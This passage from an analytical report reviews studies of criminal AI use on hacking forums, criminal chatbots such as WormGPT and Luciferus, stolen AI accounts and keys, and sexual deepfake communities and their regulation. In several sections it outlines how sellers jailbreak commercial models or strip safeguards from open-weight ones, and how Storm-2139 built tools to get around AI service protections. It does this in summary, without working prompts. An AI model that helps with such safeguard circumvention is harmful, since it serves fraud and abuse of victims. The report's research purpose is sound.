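*AI in the underground*, by researchers at the security company Sophos, does support the point about demand for skills. The researchers saw forum members ask each other for help with everything from basic setup to criminal technique, and saw self-described experienced users share templates and lessons. From January 2026, more people advertised to hire or work with specialists who could use AI for them, including prompt engineers. Hughes and colleagues had seen very little exchange of prompting advice beyond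 jailbreaks, so either the practice grew or Sophos looked in places where it was more common. In both cases, people sought help with AI from other people, which suggests that chatbots could not teach everyone how to use them.

### More selective forums

Dupont and colleagues studied a smaller sample that included more experienced hackers. Through Flare Systems, a company that monitors cybercrime forums, they searched for discussions of AI's malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. They kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They left out threads on sexual images, automated cryptocurrency investment and long lists of free AI tools.

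Of the 163 threads, 73 came from XSS and Exploit.in, two of the forums that vet their members. The researchers rated 31.9% of the conversations as technically expert and 28.2% as intermediate. In the remaining 39.9%, nobody showed any knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use. The sample is more elite than the other study's but still includes many beginners.

The two groups of researchers agree on most main points. Dupont and colleagues also found that fraud offered more scope for AI than malware did, and that forum members often preferred mainstream models to the criminal chatbots on sale, which they suspected were scams. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads that named a legal product, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek in 17. Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of what the researchers coded, and half of those were doubts that it was any good. The researchers judged that criminal use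 was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" and that only a small core of innovators had real expertise.

The studies differ on this core. On the open forums, Hughes and colleagues found no sellers of AI automation for running a criminal business and no serious tools that incorporated a language model. Dupont and colleagues found programmers offering to build custom systems, and a seller on Exploit.in advertising an AI caller that would telephone victims in several languages and ask for their security codes. Members also discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims without supervision. Most of this is advertising or brainstorming, and may never have worked. Still, in Rogers's account of diffusion, innovators are the first to adopt, and a study of open forums could miss them.

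Exploit.in also shows how a community can organise itself around a new tool. In March 2025 a member asked why the forum had no section for AI. Others agreed that they were falling behind, and the administrators created one.

The more experienced members worried about leaving evidence. They believed that OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the police, and they warned each other to keep names and other details out of their questions. Some suspected that criminal chatbots were traps or would take the data their users had stolen. Dupont and colleagues propose the term "change retardants" for influences that slow adoption in criminal groups, such as rumours, fear of arrest and well-known failures. A forum can therefore discourage a new practice as well as spread it.

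Two experienced hackers on the forums disagreed about how much AI helped beginners, though both were guessing about other people. One wrote that AI frightened him because a beginner who could barely code now had such powerful tools. The other thought it had only given beginners the false impression that they could write anything.

### What silence on a forum means

Much of the case against a large AI effect depends on the absence of certain posts. Hughes and colleagues looked for novices who had learned to hack with AI and found almost none, but the one attempt to count them directly failed. A language model sorted 97,895 threads and labelled 106 as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier through vibe coding. The researchers read the threads it had selected and found almost all of them mislabelled, so they did not use the figure, and the true number could be higher or lower.

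Successful users have good reasons to keep quiet, because a method loses value when others copy it and attention attracts the police. Dupont and colleagues warn that members may share only common knowledge and keep the valuable part to themselves, and that an unknown number of posts come from security analysts pretending to be criminals. The CrimeBB forums are also open to anyone who wants to join, so they leave out closed groups. Reports of attacks that relied heavily on AI agents have tended to come from sources other than these forums, as when Anthropic disclosed a state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude.

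People are also leaving the forums. Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) links the move to Telegram to police pressure and a preference for speed and convenience. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that brokers who sell access to hacked networks were also leaving in 2026. *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (Gibson, 2026) reports that takedowns have left revivals of BreachForums competing with clones, while Russian-speaking hackers have struggled to replace the relationships they had built around XSS and another forum, RAMP. XSS and BreachForums supplied nearly half of the threads in Dupont and colleagues' study, so repeating it would now be difficult.

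Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought large gains, somebody would have tried to sell them. When earlier criminal tools were hard to use, people began selling help with them, and that trade later developed into cybercrime-as-a-service. Sellers have to advertise to find customers. Even if the gains had started in private groups, tools and guides should have leaked onto the open forums by now, and anyone who could show a working method would have won a lot of admiration.

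This argument works well for tools that someone can package and sell, but less well for a model that anyone can use directly. In the study, when members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, which could already do much of the job. No market developed because the mainstream product was good enough. The more a model can do for unskilled users, the less reason they have to buy help or ask for it, so forums would be least informative about the cases where the model helps most.

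Forum members can also stop discussing a method because it works. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign that the methods had begun to work and people no longer needed to discuss them. Before that decline, however, members actively swapped strategies and reported results. There was no such period for AI-assisted hacking on these forums, at least up to the end of 2025, so it is unlikely that large numbers of forum novices had quietly become competent hackers, although a few could have.

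### Forum evidence since July 2026

Forum research from the second half of 2026 comes mainly from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a study by one such company, Bitsight, which covered thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August. Discussion of AI rose by 45% over the period, and mentions of agents and related techniques rose by 67%. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, probably in part because of takedowns and moves to closed channels. Some of the apparent growth in AI discussion may therefore reflect a change in what people still discuss openly.

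Mentions of vibe coding more than doubled, but elite hackers use the phrase as an insult for people who rely on AI without understanding the code. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards now rank open-weight models by how readily they comply with requests, and some members remove the models' safeguards themselves. Knowing how to choose and alter models is a new kind of expertise, and newcomers can learn it by reading the rankings.

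Bitsight also found two agents of the kind that Hughes and colleagues had said were missing. A seller on a restricted forum was offering one that automatically scans a list of targets for weaknesses. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Another member demonstrated an agent that had found a software flaw and drafted a plan to exploit it. If tools like these work, their makers should soon have competitors and satisfied customers, and some of that trade should reach the open forums.

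Other companies make stronger claims. Rapid7 argues that AI lets more people do tasks that once needed more time, skill or outside help, which is nearly the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found. Flashpoint (2026) reported finding more than 22 million "illicit AI discussions" in the first half of the year. As with the 97,895 threads, a count of discussions is weak evidence of how many people succeeded at anything. But Flashpoint's analysts also concluded, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), that much of the criminal tooling had disappeared from public view. If they are right, the open forums may already be a poor guide to what skilled criminals do with AI.

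The forums remain a better guide to novices, who have fewer private contacts. In December 2026, the Russian outlet CNews reported a warning from the security company Positive Technologies that sellers were selling beginners ordinary language models disguised as special hacking tools (*Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО*, 2026). Some beginners still could not tell the difference four years after ChatGPT's release.

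## Criminal chatbots and stolen AI accounts sold on forums

Sellers have been passing off ordinary language models as hacking tools since early 2023. The usual product is a criminal chatbot, also called Dark AI, which is marketed for crime and is generally an existing model with its safeguards removed. Sellers also offer stolen access to mainstream models. In both trades, the capability comes from a model that someone else trained, and the forum adds packaging and customers.

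### How a model becomes a product

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined how people built and sold criminal chatbots in 2023. To get a model that would answer criminal requests, sellers either took an open-weight model that someone had already altered to answer anything, or paid for a commercial model and added a jailbreak to whatever the customer typed. They then put a website or chat window in front of the model, gave it a new name and advertised it on forums, sometimes with a free copy for members to try. Most sellers charged by the month.

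Someone who buys access to a criminal chatbot doesn't need to know how to jailbreak a model. Jailbreaks soon stop working, and a subscriber can rely on the seller to find new ones.

Dupont and colleagues also found programmers who offered, for a fee, to install and host models for people without the hardware or expertise. In April 2026, Sophos came across Apex AI, a tool for carding, hacking and writing malware, but did not check whether it worked. The seller of Apex AI also ran competitions and offered members $50 for utilities they shared.

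Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine forums and markets and found 25 adverts for 14 services. They added 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate sites where anyone can publish a chatbot that runs on another company's model. They identified or inferred which model 205 of these 212 products used, and found only eight models among them.

The products were fragile because they relied on so few models. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. By March 2024 only four of these still worked, though 24 of the 25 adverts were still up. Three of the services had stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models that January, and two had lost their websites.

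### From WormGPT to Luciferus

WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, took payments from July to September 2023. Lin and colleagues found two of its cryptocurrency addresses and counted 84 payments worth $28,325, which they called "staggering". That is a lot for two months, but probably no more than 84 customers paid through those addresses. Some of them may never have received access. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service and never received access to any of them, and other WormGPT buyers complained of the same thing.

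WormGPT's operators announced that they were closing it because of media pressure. Hughes and colleagues quote a similar complaint from forum users who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot, which the researchers do not name. The users called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They added that it ran on GPT-J 6B, and that anyone could get the same results from that model or better ones from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

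They had a motive to play down a product that was attracting unwelcome attention, and nobody confirmed who they were. But the more critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion. The description may even have been generous, because GPT-J is a much weaker model than ChatGPT. Apart from the missing safeguards, customers were probably paying for something worse than the free version of ChatGPT.

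New names of malicious AI products kept appearing in the forum threads that Dupont and colleagues collected in 2025. Users named 27 products in 50 threads, but mentioned only six of them more than twice.

| Product | Threads mentioning it (of 50) |
|---|---|
| WormGPT | 13 |
| FraudGPT | 9 |
| DarkGPT | 8 |
| ChaosGPT | 3 |
| GhostGPT | 3 |
| SpamGPT | 3 |

WormGPT still led the list long after its operators announced they were closing it, and one member mentioned it only to warn others that it was now a scam. Some people could not find the products they had heard about. A member who had seen GhostGPT in the news asked whether it even existed, and another replied that it was a Telegram bot connected to a jailbroken ChatGPT. When someone promoted a model called Nytheon AI, a reader pointed out that the post spelled the name two ways and that the website was down.

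Interest in the old brands had slipped a little further by 2026. In the Bitsight forum data that Pogorelec reported, mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7% between February and August. Mentions of phishing fell by about as much, while mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Someone was still running a service under the WormGPT name, however, and a breach earlier in the year exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users.

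*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a newer product, Luciferus, which a seller advertised on Exploit.in in August 2026. The advert listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, and the most expensive was called Prince of Darkness. The product's own website listed lower prices and plainer names. The seller claimed that Luciferus ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Researchers at Sophos could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

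The researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it produced the code with an explanation in Russian. The test shows that Luciferus complies with such requests, as an altered open-weight model from elsewhere would too. The researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show whether a novice could do anything with it.

Luciferus is probably less likely to stop working than the products of 2023, because a seller who hosts an open-weight model does not need a working jailbreak or depend on OpenAI to keep an old model online. It is probably also more capable, but because of the work of whoever trained the underlying model. As open-weight models improve, criminal chatbots will improve even if their sellers do not become more skilled.

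### Stolen accounts and keys

Forum members who want the strongest models usually need access to the mainstream services. They can buy a stolen account or a stolen API key, which is a code that lets software use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. One seller in Dupont and colleagues' data asked $80 for a Google account with a subscription that normally cost $250 a month. A reseller in the Bitsight data offered the open-weight model GLM for about a twentieth of the official price.

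Stolen access provides free computing under someone else's name, so the provider bans and bills the wrong person. It does not make the model more capable or remove its trained refusals. Hughes and colleagues found an active resale trade, partly because members kept reaching their usage limits. In 2026 they also saw more sellers taking money for Claude access they did not have. Sophos watched two newcomers quickly attract interest and endorsements for their offers of cheap access, but the endorsements may not have been genuine, since carding sellers had long known how to arrange favourable reviews.

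A Microsoft lawsuit gives the most detailed picture of such a business. The company filed it in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people, and two months later named four defendants, apparently living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote tools for getting around the safeguards of AI services. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. The group accessed the services with customers' credentials it had collected from public sources, and it gave buyers detailed instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual deepfakes of celebrities.

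Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. Three of the four named defendants allegedly had their own versions of the same program, which relayed requests to AI services. Three of the seven alleged users had gained unlawful access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so they may have just wanted to use AI for free.

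If the plaintiff's allegations are accurate, the misuse relied on both the model and the community. Microsoft's service produced the images, but a user would have struggled to get them without the stolen keys, software and instructions.

Early in the case, a court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Members speculated about the defendants' identities and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another, and one message described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft presented these quarrels as evidence of a powerful deterrent. This evidence covers only the first weeks, though, and other sellers were still offering access to stolen keys in 2026.

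One of those sellers built MONST3R-AI, an autonomous scanning tool that Bitsight found on a restricted forum. It comes without a model. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, and the owners of the keys pay for the scans. Pogorelec writes that this bypasses the providers' safety training. A stolen key alone probably wouldn't do that, because it gives access to the same model with the same refusals. The tool presumably also contains a jailbreak or presents its requests as legitimate security work. Bitsight expects thieves to start selling keys specifically for scanners like this.

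### Adverts and actual use

Security companies have reported rapid growth in supply. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon said in a talk that her team studied 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets, and found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Most of the products were jailbroken or stolen AI services, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents.

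A few products could generate many posts, which is one reason for caution about the increase. According to Kaiser, sellers use Telegram bots to distribute their products automatically, and they advertise the same product in several places so that one channel can replace another after a takedown.

Sellers can also easily label their products "AI". Sophos saw a seller promote an update of Cobalt Strike, an established attack tool, partly by advertising a new connection to Claude. The researchers thought such features mainly offered convenience and automation.

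Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with a criminal chatbot, and discussion of these products in their data had been falling since early 2024. The two findings are compatible because an advert costs almost nothing to post and can stay up long after the product has stopped working, as most of the 2023 products did. Halcyon also searched Telegram, where some of the trade may have gone, so the academic forum data could miss satisfied customers on Telegram. But Halcyon's count of posts does not show that such customers exist.

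Usage figures can overstate criminal demand. Lin and colleagues reported that the malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. They found candidates partly with a filter for sexual and other inappropriate text, then counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave one usable answer in three attempts at a harmful request. Many users may have wanted an uncensored chatbot for something other than crime.

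Renewals would be better evidence, because a customer who pays for a third month has probably found some use for the product. Lin and colleagues' payment records do not separate renewals from first purchases, but a customer database like the one exposed in the WormGPT breach might. Kaiser mentioned that criminals were apparently looking for pirated copies of one tool for defeating identity checks, which suggests they at least believe it works. Providers can check their logs to see what people made with stolen access, and investigators can look for traces of a product in crimes.

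To isolate what the seller had added, researchers would also have to compare novices using the criminal chatbot with similar novices using the underlying model. If both groups did equally well, the product's uplift would come entirely from the model, and the seller's contribution would be bringing it to people who would not have found it themselves.

### From criminals to extremists

Neves (2026) argues in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that AI methods are passing from cybercriminals to violent extremists through people who belong to both communities and through tools that sellers market directly to extremists.

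The stronger part of the argument is the overlap in membership between cybercriminal and extremist groups. The Com, a loose online network, includes both cybercriminals and groups that blackmail people with sexual images. Neves reports that members of the hacking groups Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$ also belong to groups of nihilistic violent extremists. In March 2026, someone in a channel for these extremists shared a guide that combined instructions for violence with advice on stealing passwords and avoiding the police. Criminal know-how did reach extremists in this case, but none of the subjects Neves lists from the guide involves AI.

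The best example of AI tool marketing is a service whose creators advertised in extremist Telegram channels that it could "dox in seconds", meaning find and expose someone's private details. An earlier version of its website listed the administrator of a Com channel involved in sexual blackmail as a contact. This links the seller to the community but does not show that anyone used the tool successfully. Another advert announced a partnership with a tool that was still in development.

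Other examples are weaker. Neves cites an automated calling system on a hacking forum because extremists could use it. Neves also cites Storm-2139, whose known output was sexual images of celebrities. Islamic State supporters discussed criminal chatbots on the messaging platform Rocket.Chat and asked for advice about them, which is evidence of interest. In these cases, Neves does not trace any AI method from a criminal forum to an extremist who then used it to cause harm.

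Extremists can also learn about AI without help from criminals. In June 2025, Islamic State's Khorasan branch advised its supporters on which AI tools to use. Sovereign citizens, who reject the government's authority over them, swap prompts and share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They also have their own chatbot for legal advice, Freemanbot.

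## Sexual deepfake communities on 4chan and Reddit

Sexual deepfake communities leave a fuller record of teaching than hacking forums do, because members ask for help, get it and post the results in the same public threads. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, dated between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They found that experienced members on 4chan taught others to run open-weight models on their own computers, while promoters on Reddit sent people to commercial "nudify" apps. These apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, usually for paid credits.

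Making sexual deepfakes the way 4chan members do takes know-how, much of which they get from the community. Using the apps takes hardly any, so the Reddit community's main role is to bring the apps customers. The two groups had little in common. 4chan members mentioned their favourite model for making nudes 1,049 times, while Reddit users mentioned it 18 times.

### How the researchers read the posts

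The 4chan comments came from 813 threads on the board /b/ that formed a single running conversation. 4chan caps the length of a thread, so members opened a new one whenever the old one filled up, about five times a day. Nearly everyone posted anonymously. Only 391 people used a name, and they wrote 12,069 of the comments.

Two researchers labelled 400 comments by hand, and the team used these to train software that labelled the rest. They read only text and never opened the images. The main labels describe the role someone plays in a comment:

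- Makers, whom the researchers call "genners", post generated images.
- Educators share tools and guides, or answer people who ask for them.
- Requesters ask for images, tools or information.
- Promoters advertise nudify products.
- Socialisers chat, react and repost, and they wrote most of the comments.

Someone who posts an image and later answers a technical question therefore counts once as a maker and once as an educator.

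On 200 further comments, the software had an F1 score of 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions such as asking or sharing. A perfect score, with no missed or wrong labels, is 1. The researchers report that most of the errors were missed labels, which would make their counts too low. The software still made many errors on actions, and some of the study's best-known numbers depend on the action labels.

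### Teaching on 4chan

Educators wrote 3,659 comments, or 1.3% of the total, while makers wrote about 29%. Comment share is a poor measure of educators' influence, because hundreds of people can read one guide without replying to it.

Most members who asked for resources wanted to make images themselves, and three-quarters of these requests were for things like models, prompts and LoRAs. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 LoRAs in circulation that imitated 141 female celebrities. When someone shared a LoRA, 89.7% of the reactions were positive, but 30% of the reactions to links for nudify apps were negative. Rogers would have called this a matter of compatibility, since people who enjoy adjusting their own models have little respect for a finished product. But members also discussed hosted models, and xAI's Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than the open-weight Stable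 Diffusion.

In one exchange from October 2025, a user asked for a guide to preparing training images. An educator who had saved a copy posted it, and the user thanked him and later posted a first generated image. On the hacking forums, researchers hardly ever saw one user teach another in public and the learner then produce a result.

A few people did much of the teaching that researchers can trace. The ten named users who drew the most replies and reactions wrote 290 educator comments, and teaching made up 3.7% of their posts, compared with 0.5% for other named users. They also posted far more images than the others, so the best-known makers were often teachers too. However, about 90% of all educator comments were anonymous, so researchers can't tell how many people wrote them.

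The public threads also led users to private groups. The researchers counted users as veterans if they used a name or clearly knew the community's history. Veterans wrote 8% of the comments but 34% of those that mentioned a particular encrypted messaging app. Some said they moved their more extreme images there, and one said this was because such groups were not "technically covered in the law". The data don't include anything members taught each other in those groups.

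### Thousands of requests for images

People who could not make images often asked others to make them, but the community was far more willing to share tools and information. The software found 17,702 requests for images, of which only 62 (0.4%) received an image in reply. Across requests of every kind, 983 of 26,523 succeeded. If the categories do not overlap, the remaining requests were mostly for tools or information, and about one in ten of them succeeded.

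Medeiros and colleagues suggest that this gap may push people to learn from educators or to pay for a nudify app. That is plausible, but nobody tracked what the disappointed requesters did next.

The count of 62 successful requests is probably too low. More than 7,000 requests drew at least one reply, and the software may have missed some replies that met the request. A maker could also have posted an image in the thread without replying to anyone. The software's labels are also inconsistent, since it found 17,702 comments asking for images but only 9,780 comments by requesters of any kind. But even if ten times as many requests had succeeded, more than 96% would still have failed.

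### Whether educators turn members into makers

Of the study's 391 named users, 172 posted generated images. Of these, 101 were already making images when the researchers first saw them. The other 71 started in a different role, nearly always as socialisers, and 40 of them (56.3%) had been in contact with an educator before they posted their first image.

The figure does not show that educators create makers, because the study does not give the share of contact with educators among the 219 named users who never posted an image. If most of them had such contact too, it could have made no difference, or even been associated with a lower chance of becoming a maker.

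Suppose that 30% of the 219 users who did not become makers, about 66 people, had contact. Then 40 of the 106 users with contact became makers (38%), compared with 31 of the 184 without contact (17%), so the rate would be more than twice as high among users with contact. If instead 56% of the 219 had contact, the same share as among the new makers, the two rates would be equal.

| Hypothetical share of the 219 with educator contact | Became makers, with contact | Became makers, without contact |
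|---|---|---|
| 15% | 55% | 14% |
| 30% | 38% | 17% |
| 56% | 24% | 24% |
| 70% | 21% | 32% |

The shares in the first column are invented, and the rates are calculated from them and the study's counts of 40, 31 and 219. The true shares and rates are unknown.

A low share would not settle the question either, because someone who comments 500 times has more chances both to encounter an educator and to post an image than someone who comments five times. The selection problem with carding forums also applies here, since the user who wanted a guide to training images in October had presumably already decided to make some. The educator may have saved that user weeks, or made success possible, but probably did not provide the motive.

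Some of the 71 may not have been new to making images. The archive begins on 9 June 2025, so a person who had posted images for years would count as a newcomer if their first comment after that date was a joke. Missing cases could move the 56.3% figure in either direction, though Medeiros and colleagues say it may be a lower bound because they could not count anyone who became a maker before June.

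Finally, over 95% of the comments were anonymous, so the calculation rests on a few hundred unusual users who chose to be recognisable. The researchers already have a record of who replied to whom, so they could work out the missing share for the 219 and compare new makers with other members who had posted equally often by the same date. This would not account for differences in motive, but it would show whether there is an association to explain.

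### Referral credits on Reddit

Reddit users could use a nudify app without an educator once they knew it existed. The apps gave users credits towards more images when other people followed their personal referral links. Some promoters described this as multi-level marketing, in which customers earn by recruiting more customers.

Medeiros and colleagues selected six subreddits about sexual AI content, where much of the discussion concerned fictional characters. They searched for the names of commercial apps and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned at least one, or 4.7% of the total. They checked 400 of these by hand and found one mistake. Users linked to 54 apps in total.

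Much of what looks like a community on Reddit may have been a few advertisers and their software. The most active promoter posted 88 referral links in eight days, and the next most active posted 42 in one day. Nine of the ten most active promoters advertised the same app. One July post kept receiving replies with referral links until late November, sometimes ten in quick succession from one account, and the researchers suspect that bots wrote some of them. Promoters also clicked on each other's links to collect free credits, which brought in no new users.

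One app then stopped giving credits for referrals, which created a natural experiment. Promotion of that app fell sharply, and some promoters moved to its competitors. The timing of the drop and these moves are fairly good evidence that people had been promoting the app to earn credits. They do not show that fewer people used the app or made images with it. Researchers would need the company's sales or visitor numbers from before and after the change to test that.

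### Civitai's removal of real people

The supply of models provides a second natural experiment. Civitai is a website where people share image models and LoRAs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly available models that imitated real people, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models examined closely, 96% targeted women, from film stars to Instagram users with few followers.

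People who could not make a model themselves could also offer a reward, called a bounty, to someone who would. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) identified 321 bounties for deepfakes on the site, of which 289 targeted women. Only 23 of those 289 counted as sexual requests, but whoever receives a model of a woman's face can use it to make sexual images even if the request was for something else.

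In May 2025, Civitai stopped hosting models of real people. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources on 4chan rose in July and August, then fell. Members directed each other to other hosts and file-sharing services, and one said that an admired maker released LoRAs only by torrent because he was American. Medeiros and colleagues suggest the rise in mentions may reflect displacement, in which an activity moves elsewhere after an intervention.

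The evidence for displacement is thin. The 4chan data start in June, after the removal, so there is no earlier baseline. The rise came two months late and may have had another cause, such as a popular new model. The data also measure discussion rather than downloads. People ask where to find something when it becomes harder to find, so a burst of questions could equally mean that the removal was working. The later fall could mean that members had found new suppliers or that some had given up.

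The removal also came after the 15 million downloads, and *Deepfakes on Demand* points out that anyone with a copy can make unlimited images. Civitai's decision could therefore most hinder newcomers and people targeting a new victim, but both groups are hard to identify in an anonymous thread.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

Deepfake communities have moved between platforms. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes them as an "entry point" where new users learn from experienced ones, and lists Reddit, 4chan, Telegram and Discord among the places they have used. One of the earliest communities, the subreddit r/deepfakes, had more than 90,000 subscribers. A week after Reddit banned it, someone launched MrDeepFakes, which became one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes and lasted seven years.

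MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) studies what happened on three other sites up to the end of September. One is 4chan's board for adult requests, and the paper calls the other two Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

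They used a method called synthetic control. For each section that hosted sexual deepfakes, they built a stand-in by weighting the same site's other pornographic sections to match the deepfake section as closely as possible before the two events. The estimated effect is the gap between the real section and its stand-in afterwards.

| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week |
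|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 (not significant) | No reliable estimate |

Cuevas and Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the approaching law moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. The claim that activity did not fall is well supported for these three sites, since no section showed a significant decrease.

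Displaced members of MrDeepFakes seem unlikely to account for most of the growth. According to an earlier study that Cuevas and Ribeiro cite, the site had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts, or roughly 130 posts a week over its lifetime. Weekly posts on Website A alone rose by more than five times that number. Either former members must have become much more active after moving, or many other people must have started posting.

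Better image models could explain some of the growth. The stand-ins consist of ordinary pornography, so they would not rise when AI images became easier to make, and the method would attribute any growth caused by better models to the closure. This is a serious weakness when trying to separate the community's influence from the model's.

The timing also raises doubts. Activity on Website A began to diverge in mid-March, before both the House vote and the closure and around the time of a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. 4chan also had so few comparable boards that the lowest p-value the test could produce was 0.1, which most researchers would not call significant. Because the vote and the closure came a week apart, the study cannot separate their effects.

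Cuevas and Ribeiro also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, and 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of these requests seemed to be for private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, the software identified 6,098 requests for celebrities and only 190 for people the requester knew or other private individuals. Two boards on the same website can therefore give very different impressions of who the victims are. LoRAs of famous women are common enough to be shared, but someone who requests a deepfake of a classmate has to supply the photos.

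Many people still asked strangers for images in 2025, which suggests that easy apps had not made communities unnecessary. The requesters may have wanted to avoid paying, or may have tried an app and disliked the result. Some probably enjoyed the audience. A better model would remove the first two reasons, but people who enjoy an audience would still have a reason to post.

### Whom the TAKE IT DOWN Act reaches

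President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The first of its two main parts took effect immediately. It makes "knowingly publishing" intimate images of someone without their consent a crime, whether the images are real or AI-made (quoted in Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

The second part applies to platforms and took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. After a victim sends a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says the duty covers websites, apps and services that offer a forum for users' content, and that each violation can cost $53,088.

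Together, the law's two parts cover the person who posts an image and the site that hosts it. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake and shows it to nobody has not broken this law, although the victim may suffer badly on finding out. Medeiros and colleagues list educators, requesters, promoters and tool developers among those it does not cover. An educator can publish guides and answer questions, and a promoter can post referral links, as long as neither publishes an image of a victim. Other laws, such as the general federal rule against aiding a crime, might apply to an educator who knowingly helped with a particular publication, but they would be much harder to apply to a guide written for the general public.

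Members of the 4chan community knew about the Act but were mostly unconcerned. One asked whether the police had arrested anyone for their posts. Another said no, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. These conversations took place before the removal duty began and before anyone had been convicted.

The removal duty also helps victims most on large platforms that keep images for years and have something to lose by ignoring requests. 4chan explains how to send a request, but its threads disappear within days, often before anyone could act on it. Website A appeared to ignore removal requests, and its registration and hosting records pointed to Belize.

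### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, enforces the removal duty. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies to remind them of the duty, including Reddit, Discord, Meta and X but not 4chan (FTC, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the agency opened a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act or that offer no way to ask for removal.

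The next day, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC's complaint was that they had no process for requesting removal. In its template for the letters, the FTC treats a nudify site as a "covered platform", like a social network. A nudify company could presumably satisfy the agency by adding a request form and answering it promptly, then go on selling fake nudes. The Act therefore applies to toolmakers as hosts, and only if their sites count as forums for users' content.

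In September the FTC was still asking for reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act appears to have become public by then, though investigations can take longer than four months and some companies may have complied after a letter.

Prosecutors have gone further in enforcing the Act's criminal part. In April 2026 James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, said he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He made over 700 images and posted them to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The sentence also covered cyberstalking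 and obscene images of child sexual abuse, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for only publishing a deepfake of an adult.

Strahler was also easier to catch than most people in these communities. He had repeatedly called and texted his victims, and they went to the police. Someone who makes deepfakes anonymously and never contacts the women in them leaves investigators far less evidence. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such prosecutions were becoming more difficult.

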